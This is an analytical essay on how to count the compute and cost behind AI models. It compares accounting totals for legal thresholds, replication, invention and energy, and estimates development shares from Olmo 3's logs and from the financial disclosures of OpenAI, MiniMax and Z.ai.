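In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) set out seven principles for rules that depend on compute or cost. The first is to count everything a project used, including all the work upstream of the final system. Their main concern is that developers could game a rule that covers only certain kinds of work by shifting compute to other kinds. They object to the Frontier Model Forum's advice to leave out discarded branches.

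The case for counting compute from outside a model's own training run is clearest for teacher models. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% as much training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's training would leave out nearly all the compute behind its abilities.

But this example supports counting only teachers, which a contribution total already includes, and not runs that supplied neither weights nor data. To justify counting those runs, one has to show that developers could hide compute that improved the model by labeling it "experiment".

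Suppose a developer trains ten full-size models that differ only in their random seeds, and releases the best. The European Commission counts rejected answers because the developer needed them to find the best ones. By the same reasoning, all ten training runs would count. But the nine unreleased models look like discarded branches, which the Forum leaves out and the Commission appears to exempt. This inconsistency probably does little harm. Repeated runs of the ScaleRL recipe reached almost the same performance ceiling, so training ten models to pick one would take ten times the compute for a small gain.

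Searching for better settings can bring larger gains, as the switch to more precise arithmetic did in the ScaleRL study's early tests. Such experiments improve later models, but any developer who reads the study can now make the same change without repeating the runs. The developer would still have to do the final training run.

Casper and colleagues also exclude from the total the compute behind open resources that existed before the project (their second principle) and work done only to reduce risks to society (their third). If open resources include open-weight models, Cursor could leave Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 out of the total for Composer 2.5, even though Composer inherited those weights. For most models built on open weights, a rule meant to count everything would then give a much lower figure than the weight-lineage total.

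### A definition based on cause and effect

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for hard legal limits on AI compute, defines total compute by cause and effect. The "compute causal graph" of a model's output contains every earlier computation that could have changed the output by giving a different result. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to think it had no influence. A model's training compute is the sum over its whole graph, including data preparation and the training of any teacher model. The count works backwards through each contributing model and stops where a person significantly changed the material passed on.

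For DeepSeek-R1, the graph runs from the final RL back through the 800,000 examples to Dev2, Dev1 and R1-Zero. Humans rewrote some of R1-Zero's answers, which might end the chain for those answers, but R1-Zero stays in the graph because of the rest. The graph's total is therefore close to the contribution total.

Aguirre leaves out of the graph trials that developers discard "on the basis of human judgment", even though a different result in an ablation could have changed the recipe and so the weights. Aguirre therefore agrees with Casper and colleagues about teachers, but would not count most failed runs.

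This human-judgement cut-off will be hard to apply as AI systems do more of the research. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a developer that uses a regulated model to discover a new architecture and then trains a second model with less compute. Suppose the first model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the second takes 3 × 10²⁵. If no person significantly changed the design, the second model's total under Aguirre's definition is 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above California's threshold. If an engineer did, the total could fall to 3 × 10²⁵. The total therefore varies almost eightfold depending on what counts as a significant change. The larger figure would also count towards any model that the second one helped to design, and in time the threshold would no longer single out the most capable models.

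### What a discarded run leaves behind

Suppose two developers carry out the same final run, with the same data, settings and random seed, but one found the settings through 300 trials and the other read them in the first developer's paper. Their models are identical and therefore equally capable, yet a total that included the trials would rank one far above the other. I think this is the best reason to leave failed runs out of any figure meant to indicate capability.

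Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate compute to performance, support the same conclusion. Heim and Koessler argue that these formulas describe performance as a function of pretraining compute, so there is no empirical basis for a threshold on a broader total. Taken literally, their argument would also rule out counting RL, which is hard to defend now that RL uses so much compute. The ScaleRL curves relate RL compute to performance, but only the compute of a single run. None of these formulas uses the total compute of a model's development.

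Many models also tend to use the results of the same experiment. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 listed for its model, and even that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.001% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base. The total compute used to develop the transformer is higher, since Barnett could count only published experiments, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to charge to DeepSeek-V3-Base.

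Casper and colleagues' second principle would presumably exempt later developers from counting the compute used for published research. The developer that did the research would still have to count that compute, so two developers using the same idea would report different totals.

### Would charging for tests discourage them?

A rule that counted ablations and safety analyses might lead developers to run fewer of them, since a developer just below a compute threshold could stay there by skipping them. This work can use more compute than the final training runs. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a 7-billion-parameter speech model from the AI lab Kyutai. Ablations and safety analyses took 11% of the compute, while training the final models took less than 4%.

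The size of this effect would depend on the law. A developer far above or far below a threshold would have no reason to skip a test. Under a hard cap, such as the 10²⁷ FLOP that Aguirre suggests, every counted trial would leave less compute for the final run, so the pressure to skip tests would be greater. Some of that pressure might be useful. Barnett expects researchers with scarce compute to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The Moshi project had room for such savings, since debugging and failed runs used almost 14% of its compute.

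Casper and colleagues' exemption for safety work deals with part of the problem by letting a developer exclude work done only to reduce societal risks, provided that an auditor could check the justification. In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety-oriented training. They argue that it is often hard to distinguish from capability training, and that safety techniques can make a model more capable.

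A safety exemption is hard to apply to a run repeated after repairing a flawed grader. The repair makes the model safer by stopping it from learning to cheat, and more capable by helping RL teach the intended skill. An exemption limited to work done only for safety wouldn't cover the repeated run. A looser exemption would let developers relabel ordinary training as safety work, which is the kind of gaming that Casper and colleagues want to prevent. Evaluations and red-teaming are easier to exempt because they don't change the weights, and the Commission already exempts them. Limiting the exemption to testing would protect the work most at risk of being cut and be harder to abuse.

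### Inventing a recipe and copying it

Developers often copy each other's recipes, though rarely as exactly as in the identical-models example. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

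If copying reduces the need for experiments, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their compute on final runs. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this pattern, since MiniMax fits it and Z.ai doesn't. Both companies still spend more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not made experiments unnecessary.

Even a partial saving can make the development total a poor guide to capability. Suppose an inventor uses 210 units of compute on experiments and 70 on the final run, for a total of 280. A follower produces an equally good model with 80 units on experiments and 70 on the final run, for a total of 150. A threshold of 200 units would regulate the inventor and exempt the follower, although the models pose the same risks.

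Novelty has a similar effect within a single lab. The full development of Moshi's text backbone, a fairly standard language model, took about 6.5 times as much compute as its final training. For the main speech model, which worked in a new way, the ratio was about 40. Excluding the backbone, the project used roughly 3 million GPU-hours, based on figures from López-Rauhut and colleagues. That is more than the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with almost 100 times as many parameters, though the two projects may have used different chips. Kyutai used so much compute because it had a lot to find out, and the total is a poor measure of Moshi's capability.

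A final-run figure is just as misleading for anyone who wants to know how much compute it took to find the recipe. A lab that planned to invent something like Moshi and budgeted only for the final training would have less than 4% of the compute Kyutai used.

### Dividing one research programme among three models

Charging experiments to models also requires a way to divide the compute used for research that serves several models. Casper and colleagues treat basic research as a grey area. Suppose a developer uses 300 units of compute on a research programme that contributes to three models, and 100, 40 and 10 units on their final runs, for a total of 450.

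| Model | Final run | Research charged in full to each | Research split equally | Research split by final-run size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| Medium | 40 | 340 | 140 | 120 |
| Small | 10 | 310 | 110 | 30 |
| Sum | 150 | 1,050 | 450 | 450 |

A legal threshold of 250 units would cover all three models under the first method, none under the equal split, and only the large one under the proportional split.

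Charging all the research to each model makes sense for estimating how much compute the developer would have needed to make only that model, if it depended on all the research. But this obscures the difference between the models, because the large model's total is only 29% higher even though its final run took ten times as much compute as the small one's. Charging the research in full is also harder to justify here than charging a shared base model in full, because the research only guided how the models were trained and supplied no weights.

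An equal split has the same weakness here as it does for a shared base. If the developer cancelled the small model, the large model's total would rise from 200 to 250 even though the large model itself had not changed.

Splitting the research compute in proportion to final-run size multiplies every final-run figure by three. The models keep the same ranking, and the new totals add only one piece of information, the developer's overall ratio of total compute to final-run compute. That ratio can also change after the models are released. If a fourth model with a final run of 50 units later used the same research, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.5, and the large model's total would drop from 300 to 250.

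Carbon accounting has the same problem. The international standard for life-cycle assessment, ISO 14044, offers three procedures for a shared process: dividing its emissions in proportion to a physical quantity, dividing them in proportion to economic value, or widening the boundary so that no division is needed. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, find that none of these suits an open base model, because nobody can observe how much each user runs it or earns from it. If every organisation that deployed Llama 3 reported the full emissions from its training, those emissions would be counted thousands of times. One solution they discuss is for only the company that trained the model to report them.

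A developer has better information about its own models, so it could divide its research compute among them in proportion to each model's compute or revenue, but the choice between these would still be arbitrary. Recording the 300 units once, for the developer as a whole, avoids the choice and gives the correct total of 450.

### Choosing a total for each purpose

The table matches five purposes to totals and applies them to the five-run project described earlier, whose development total was 100 × 10²¹ FLOP.

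| Purpose | Suitable total | Figure for the five-run project |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting capability | Weight-lineage total, with teachers listed separately | 69 × 10²¹ FLOP, plus 12 × 10²¹ for the teacher |
| Setting a legal threshold for capable models | Contribution total | 81 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Estimating the cost to replicate | Contribution total plus an allowance for failed runs | Probably 81 to 100 × 10²¹ FLOP |
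| Estimating the cost to invent | Development total, in GPU-hours or money | About 166,700 GPU-hours |
| Measuring energy use | Development total, in metered electricity | Not available from FLOP alone |

Even the total compute of the runs that contributed to a model's final weights is only a rough guide to its capability, because a unit of compute can improve a model more in one stage than in another. Epoch AI estimates that performance would barely have changed if OpenAI had used o1's extra training compute to continue pretraining GPT-4o. Separate figures for pretraining and RL are therefore more informative than their sum.

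**Legal thresholds.** Heim and Koessler see a compute threshold as an initial filter that selects models for closer evaluation. A developer should be able to calculate the figure before training starts. It can plan the compute for the final run and the teachers, but it can't know how many runs will fail. A contribution total also removes most of the advantage of distilling specialists instead of merging them. In the earlier example near the EU threshold, the totals for the two methods would be 11.8 and 11.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both models would exceed the threshold. Teachers from other companies would still need a separate rule.

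Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate developers than models. They point out that lawmakers in different states could disagree about whether to count restarts or failed techniques, so a model might be covered in one state but not another. They give the example of a law that applies to any company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Failed runs would then count without anyone having to divide them among models. California already combines the two approaches, since its strictest duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, as Maldonado notes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

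A spending threshold could miss a capable model built by a company that copied a recipe cheaply. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, which could catch some of the models that either one alone would miss. New York's RAISE Act originally used both, but amendments in March 2026 removed its $100 million minimum for compute cost and its coverage of distilled models.

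A developer replicating a model from a known recipe can skip most of the exploration, but it should still expect some failed runs and retuning, since RL settings often don't transfer from one model to another. If the training data and teachers are public, the compute needed for replication could be close to the weight-lineage total. The original development total is a poor estimate of that compute, and even the original developer may not have needed all of it. Barnett likewise distinguishes the compute that researchers used to develop an innovation from the compute they needed.

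The development total is the right measure of the compute used to invent a method. It should be counted in GPU-hours or money because experiments tend to run at low utilisation. Research by other organisations should be included in an estimate of how much compute the whole field needed to reach a result, but not in a company's budget.

Every run uses electricity, whether or not it succeeds. ISO 14044 normally lets an assessment leave out a process only if it accounts for less than about 1% of the energy or mass, and experiments far exceed that. For BLOOM, an open language model, the final run produced 37% of the project's emissions. Bashir and colleagues put a project's total GPU-hours at 2 to 3 times those of the final run for familiar architectures and up to 25 times for new ones.

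Operation counts are also a poor measure of electricity use. Recomputation uses energy even though the official rules exclude it from the FLOP count, and chips also use energy while idle. For BLOOM, active GPU computation drew only 54.5% of the total power, idle servers drew 32%, and shared infrastructure drew the rest.

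## How much is left out in a fully documented project?

Calculating the total compute used in development requires a record of every run, including the failures, and few developers publish one. The most detailed record for a reasoning model covers Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The models come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

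*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the GPU-hours and electricity for the whole project. The final runs of the four models took 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, for a total of 8.34 million, or 5.6 times the final runs alone. Generating training data took another 4.87 million hours on a different type of chip. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory trained the models, so some of these figures can be checked.

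### What counts as a final run

The laboratory did its training and experiments on Nvidia H100 chips in a Texas data centre. Morrison and colleagues logged the chips' power draw more than once a second and multiplied the readings by about 2.1 to account for the rest of the servers and overheads such as cooling. This multiplier affects the energy figures but not the GPU-hours.

A run counts as final if its weights contributed to a released model. For the SFT of the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, or about 36,900 GPU-hours in total. They then averaged the weights from two of the four runs. Morrison and colleagues list only those two runs, about 18,100 GPU-hours, as final. The other two presumably count as development, along with ablations, data experiments and failed runs. The 1.49 million GPU-hours are therefore close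 to a weight-lineage total for the whole model family.

The laboratory also released several "RL-Zero" models, which it made by applying RL directly to the 7B base model, but the list of final runs omits them. If the development figure includes their GPU-hours, it is slightly too high.

The laboratory's own cost figure covers much less than the full 8.34 million GPU-hours. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32B Think model, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. That is 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The figure includes downtime and the learning-rate sweeps, but not the earlier work of developing the recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. At the same price, the full total would cost $16.7 million.

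### Why the data-generation hours don't add up with the rest

The laboratory generated much of its synthetic data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD MI250X chips. The work included writing example answers for SFT and preference training, and filtering questions for RL. For some programming questions, a model wrote up to 16 answers and the team kept the ones that passed the tests. To filter the RL questions, the team had the 7B model answer each one eight times and dropped any it got right more than 62.5% of the time. The hours used on Frontier therefore include generating many answers that never reached a training set.

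Morrison and colleagues warn that an hour on one of these chips isn't comparable to an hour on an H100. Each MI250X contains two processors, which they count as separate GPUs, and they put the average power of each processor at 200 watts, compared with about 600 watts for an H100 doing equivalent work. One of their summary tables still adds the two kinds of hour together to get 13.2 million. That sum would make the whole project 8.9 times the final runs, but the number has no clear meaning.

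Energy is a better common unit. Their carbon figures imply that data generation used about 2,030 megawatt-hours (MWh), slightly more than the 1,950 MWh for all the final runs. Including data generation raises the ratio of total energy to final-run energy from 5.3 to 6.3. Energy still doesn't measure the number of operations, because the two chips may perform different amounts of arithmetic for the same electricity.

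Most of the data-generation hours belong in the contribution total, though some of the data may have been used only in experiments. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer could leave out all of these hours because the laboratory published the resulting datasets.

### Development shares by stage

Morrison and colleagues break down the GPU-hours by stage in an appendix. The last column below shows total GPU-hours divided by final-run GPU-hours, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − development share).

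| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | Development, GPU-hours | Development share | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% | 40 |
| SFT | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% | 14 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% | 35 |
| RL, training | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% | 14 |
| RL, generating rollouts | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% | 11 |
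| All stages | 1,485,329 | 6,849,711 | 82.2% | 5.6 |

Development took 92.2% of the GPU-hours across the post-training stages, so their total was 12.9 times that of their final runs. Post-training made up 9% of the GPU-hours in all final runs but 21% of the whole project's, so counting only the final runs would understate its share by more than half.

The factor is very sensitive to small changes in the share when the share is close to 100%. A share of 97% gives a factor of 33, and 98% gives 50. The factor for preference training is high mainly because the four final runs were so small. Together they took fewer than 2,000 GPU-hours, so even a modest number of trials uses far more compute.

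RL has the opposite problem, since its trials take a lot of compute. To judge a dataset, Ettinger and colleagues trained on it alone for 500 to 1,000 steps, while the final run for the first 32B Think model lasted 750 steps. They couldn't test every combination of data and settings, and they reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model to save time and compute. With more chips, they would probably have run more experiments, so the 91% to 93% may partly reflect how much compute they had.

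Despite the high factors in post-training, 76% of the development hours went into pretraining, mid-training and data mixing. Morrison and colleagues attribute the high overall development share to the pipeline's many stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Their table supports this for mid-training but much less for post-training, since the development share would still be 79.5% without any post-training.

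### Why "roughly 5×" and 5.6 are both right

Morrison and colleagues write that counting only the final runs understates the project's impact "by roughly 5×", while the table gives 5.6. Most of the difference comes from the unit, because the 5.6 is a ratio of GPU-hours. Development took 80.9% of the chips' energy, which gives a factor of 5.2. The energy factor is lower because a chip drew about 580 watts on average in development and 630 watts in the final runs. A third possible figure, 4.6, is the ratio of GPU-hours in development alone to those in the final runs.

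None of these factors measures training compute in FLOP. The gap is smaller in FLOP because development work has lower utilisation, although Morrison and colleagues suggest it would be even larger. If development ran at half the utilisation of the final runs, the factor in FLOP would be 3.3.

The same training can take very different numbers of GPU-hours depending on the software. The laboratory's first RL run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days. After improving its RL software, the team repeated the run in 6 days with similar results. The development total still includes the extra GPU-hours that experiments took on the old software.

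### The extra cost of training a model to reason

The 32B Think and Instruct models share everything through the first SFT stage. The Think model then went through preference training and RL, while the Instruct model had a second, shorter round of SFT before the same two steps. The table compares the work after the models split, except in the last row.

| Measure | 32B Think | 32B Instruct | Ratio |
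|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens used for RL training | 18.7 billion | 0.56 billion | 33 |
| GPU-hours | 96,561 | 7,128 | 14 |
| Data-centre energy, MWh | 98.5 | 5.7 | 17 |
| Energy including the shared SFT, MWh | 123.3 | 30.5 | 4.0 |

The ratio of 17 is the headline result in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, but it leaves out the shared SFT, which trained both models on long reasoning examples. A developer who wanted only the Instruct model would still have had to run that stage or use a different recipe. With the shared SFT included, the Think model took four times as much energy as the Instruct model. The gap is also much smaller for the 7B models, at 1.8 times after the split.

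Generating rollouts accounts for 87% of the 32B Think model's energy after the split, but 71% of its GPU-hours. The chips that generated rollouts drew about 600 watts, while those that trained on the rollouts drew 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for the next batch. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and some reached the limit of 32,768.

The 600-watt figure is an estimate, and all four models' entries for rollout generation correspond to exactly that power. The conclusion doesn't depend much on this estimate. At 400 watts, generation's share would fall from 87% to 82%, and the ratio between the two models would fall from 17 to 16.

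The size of RL relative to pretraining depends heavily on the unit. For the 32B Think model, RL took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining and 7% as much energy. If we assume that the model generated about as many tokens as it trained on (18.7 billion), generation and training together take 8 × 32 billion × 18.7 billion, or 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so RL took about 0.5% as many operations.

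The true figure is higher, because the software discarded groups of rollouts that all received the same score. But even if the model generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, RL would take only 0.7% as many operations as pretraining. The low figure implies a utilisation of roughly 1% to 2% in RL, compared with 28% over all of pretraining. This RL run would add little to a total measured against a FLOP threshold, although it used 224 chips for weeks.

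### Three totals for the 32B Think model

The records make it possible to estimate all three totals for one model, given some assumptions about shared work.

| Total | What it adds | Added H100 GPU-hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-lineage | All runs whose weights the model inherits | 1,217,000 | 1,217,000 |
| Contribution | Training of the 7B model that filtered the RL questions | 247,000 | 1,464,000, plus up to 4.87 million hours on Frontier |
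| Development | All development for the Olmo 3 family | 6,850,000 | 8,314,000, plus the same hours on Frontier |

The weight-lineage total counts the base model in full, although the Instruct model uses it too. It includes 1,050,000 GPU-hours of pretraining, 53,000 of mid-training and training on long documents, 18,000 of SFT, 700 of preference training and 96,000 of RL. Where the team merged two runs, the total includes the compute for both.

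The RL figure is uncertain. It equals about 18 days on 224 chips, but Ettinger and colleagues describe about 5 days for the first release and another 21 for an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, so the figure matches neither the first release alone nor the two periods combined. Counting the full 26 days would add about 44,000 GPU-hours, or 4% of the weight-lineage total. The logged hours also appear to leave out the language model that graded answers to open-ended questions, since they match the number of chips used for generation and training.

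The contribution total includes the 7B model because the team used it to choose the questions for the 32B model's RL. This is a strict reading, since the 7B model contributed no text or weights. The total also counts all the data generation on Frontier toward the 32B model, although the other three models used some of the same data.

As with Nemotron 3 Ultra, the total depends on whether the training of other developers' models is counted. Much of Olmo's SFT data consists of reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Counting the pretraining of R1's base model would add 2.78 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 32B Think model's own weight-lineage total. The table leaves out the training of all outside models.

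The development total rests on the largest assumption, that all of the family's development should be attributed to the 32B Think model. That gives a factor of 6.8 over the model's own final runs. Splitting the development hours equally among the four models lowers the factor to 2.6. The factor is 5.8 if each stage's development is divided in proportion to the models' final GPU-hours in that stage, with each shared run counted once and assigned to the Think model.

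A laboratory that wanted only the 32B Think model would still have needed most of these experiments, except those specific to the Instruct models, so 5.8 and 6.8 are better guides than 2.6 to the compute needed to develop it. For most other purposes, the factor of 5.6 for the whole family is safer because it doesn't require dividing compute among the models.

### How other projects compare

The same laboratory published a similar study of its earlier models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025). It covered models with up to 13 billion parameters and a project that consisted mostly of pretraining. Development used 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours across 813 runs, an average of about 840 GPU-hours per run.

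The 2025 study found that development had about half as much impact as the final training runs, which the later study misreads as about 50% of total compute. Development used 459 MWh and the final runs used 913 MWh, so development accounted for 33% of the total energy. Its share of GPU-hours was 41%. The development share therefore grew more between the two projects than the later study suggests. In GPU-hours, it doubled from 41% to 82%, and the ratio of total to final-run compute rose from 1.7 to 5.6.

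Part of the increase may come from how the researchers classified runs. The 2025 study counts six unreleased models, which the laboratory trained for internal experiments, as final runs. Moving them to development would raise development's share of energy from 33% to 40%.

The factor was lower for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports 276,480 GPU-hours for the main run, 115,200 for ablations, and 46,080 for a restart and debugging. Development was therefore 37% of the total, for a factor of 1.6. These figures cover only pretraining and mid-training, for which Olmo 3's factor was 4.9. They leave out the stages with some of the highest factors in Olmo 3.

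The SmolLM3 figures are approximate because they come from multiplying chips by days. The playbook gives 15 days for pretraining ablations in its table but 20 in its text, and using 20 would raise the development share to 40%. The main run's 30 days include some downtime. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* gives 24 days of training, and counting the other 6 days as development would raise the factor to 2.0.

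SmolLM3's factor is low for good reasons. Hugging Face already had a working recipe from SmolLM2, and it ran most of its architecture tests on a 1-billion-parameter model. Each test took about 290 GPU-hours, or 0.1% of the main run. The company also trained the small final model on 11 trillion tokens, which made the main run large compared with the tests.

A published list of experiments can be incomplete. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose a mixture of training data, puts its reported experiments at about 34,000 GPU-hours. The whole project took an estimated 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs, so counting only the reported experiments would miss about a third of the total.

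For post-training alone, there is little to compare with Olmo 3. In an appendix to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (hosted by the publisher, Manning, as *Appendix C. Practical Issues*), Lambert (2026) writes that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much compute as the last few training runs. Lambert gives the example of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe from the Allen Institute, for which the team ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters.

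The Tülu 3 count can't be converted into a factor without GPU-hours, but its scale is still informative. The second round of SFT for Olmo 3's 7B Instruct model took 167 GPU-hours, and a thousand runs of that size would take more GPU-hours than the final post-training of all four Olmo 3 models.

In Olmo 3's post-training, development took 12 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, which is near the bottom of Lambert's range. The ratio is close to 12 for SFT and RL and reaches 34 for preference training, so no stage comes near 100. Lambert helped to develop both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so the estimate and the measurements draw on much of the same experience.

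The table compares these projects and the 2022 open model BLOOM. The BLOOM entry is based on the energy share in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024).

| Project | Work covered | Unit | Development share | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | All training stages | GPU-hours | 82% | 5.6 | Logs |
| Olmo 3 | Post-training only | GPU-hours | 92% | 12.9 | Logs |
| Earlier OLMo models | Mostly pretraining | GPU-hours | 41% | 1.7 | Logs |
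| SmolLM3 | Pretraining and mid-training | GPU-hours | 37% | 1.6 | Chips multiplied by days |
| BLOOM | Whole project | Energy | 63% | 2.7 | Published energy accounts |
| Lambert's estimate | Developing a post-training recipe | Compute | 91% to 99% | 11 to 101 | Expert judgement |

### How far Olmo 3 represents other developers

Model size is the main reason for caution. The Olmo team ran most of its experiments on small models and then applied the recipe to a larger one. If the team had used the same experiments to prepare a model whose final runs took ten times as many GPU-hours as the 32B Think model's, the family's factor would have fallen from 5.6 to about 1.6. A large company could therefore have a much lower factor, unless it also runs more and larger experiments.

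The available evidence suggests that large companies do. Morrison and colleagues point out that their share agrees with Denain and Wu's estimates for three companies, although those estimates measure spending. But this agreement doesn't test the shares for individual stages or show whether RL at a large company has a factor near 12.

The laboratory's purpose probably raises its development share. The laboratory publishes its data, code and intermediate models so that other researchers can study them, and it runs some experiments to answer research questions that a company might skip. It was also building new RL software during the project, which a company with a mature system wouldn't have to do.

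Other features of the project lower the share. The team had too few chips to test everything it wanted to, and it relied heavily on reasoning data from models that other developers had trained. A developer that trains its own specialist teachers would have to run experiments for each of them. The team stopped Olmo's final RL run after 2,300 steps because of limited compute, while the model was still improving. A longer run would have reduced the factor for RL.

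The total also depends on when the count starts. The Olmo 3 figures leave out Tülu 3 and the earlier OLMo models, whose recipes the team built on. A laboratory without that experience would probably need more trials to reach the same result.

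## How much is left out at commercial developers?

Unlike the Olmo team, commercial developers don't publish logs of every run, so outsiders have to estimate the final-run share from financial records. Denain and Wu did this for three companies by dividing the estimated cost of each company's final training runs by its total spending on research and development (R&D) compute. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Total R&D compute thus cost about 10, 4 and 8 times as much as the final runs, respectively.

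### OpenAI in 2024

The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The figures for the last quarter of the year are therefore projections. According to the documents, OpenAI's 2024 spending was $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Amortising a cost means recording it in yearly instalments. Epoch AI assumed two instalments, so it counted $2 billion of research compute. It added this to the training compute for a total of $5 billion, because OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates research from training.

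The number of instalments moderately affects the estimates. With four instalments, R&D compute would come to $7 billion and the final-run share would be about 7%. If the $1 billion was the full cost, R&D compute would come to $4 billion and the final-run share would be 12%.

For the final runs, Epoch AI counted the models that OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. Most of the estimated cost comes from GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million, or four-fifths of the $480 million implied by the 9.6% share. If the three ranges are independent, there is an 80% chance that GPT-4.5 cost between $205 million and $750 million, which is 4% to 15% of R&D compute spending.

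Reasoning training had little effect on the total. Epoch AI assumed that this training took 1% to 30% as much compute for the o-series models as training the models they started from. Even 30% of its highest estimate for GPT-4o is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $84 million at 10% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. That is less than 2% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

A later estimate of OpenAI's chips allows a rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. With steady growth in between, that is about 1.9 billion H100-hours over 2024. If R&D's share of the chips matched its share of the spending, GPT-4.5 used about 13% of R&D chip time, compared with 8% of R&D dollars. By either measure, most of the R&D compute went to other work. OpenAI may have paid more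 for its capacity than the price Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, in which case the 9.6% is somewhat low.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the training FLOP and convert it to dollars.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
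|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Release dates of the models counted | About April 2024 to March 2025 | 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Final runs, implied by the share | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Final-run share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
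| Factor | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The release dates run one quarter behind the spending because a developer pays for a training run some months before releasing the model. The length of this lag matters when spending is growing. If R&D spending rises 80% a year and the true lag is two quarters, the matching spending period should start a quarter earlier, when spending was about 14% lower. OpenAI's share would then be 11% instead of 9.6%.

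The conversion to dollars is a larger source of error. Denain and Wu ran a simulation over the ranges of price and utilisation given earlier, each time applying one price and one utilisation to all of a company's models, so the errors don't average out across models. For MiniMax's models excluding video, they give a median of 12.2% and a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, nearly a factor of two either way. The same uncertainty would put Z.ai's share at roughly 6% to 24%, which overlaps with the estimates for both other companies.

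The estimated cost of RL also depends on which of their two conflicting utilisation ranges applies. The middle of the range is about 10% in the main text and about 3% in the appendix, so an RL run costs three times as much under the appendix range. If RL makes up 10% of a model's operations, using the appendix range would raise the estimated cost of the whole final run by about 44%. The mismatch matters little for models with a small amount of RL, but it would be a serious problem for an estimate of 2026 models.

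### The effect of one video model

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of Hailuo 02, a video generator. The company published too little about it to calculate its training compute. Denain and Wu estimate that its training cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. They say this is about 40% of MiniMax's training total, but it is 56% of the $32 million in the table. If the other models are held at their median cost, going from the low end of Hailuo 02's range to the high end raises MiniMax's share from 16% to 48% and lowers the factor from 6.4 to 2.1.

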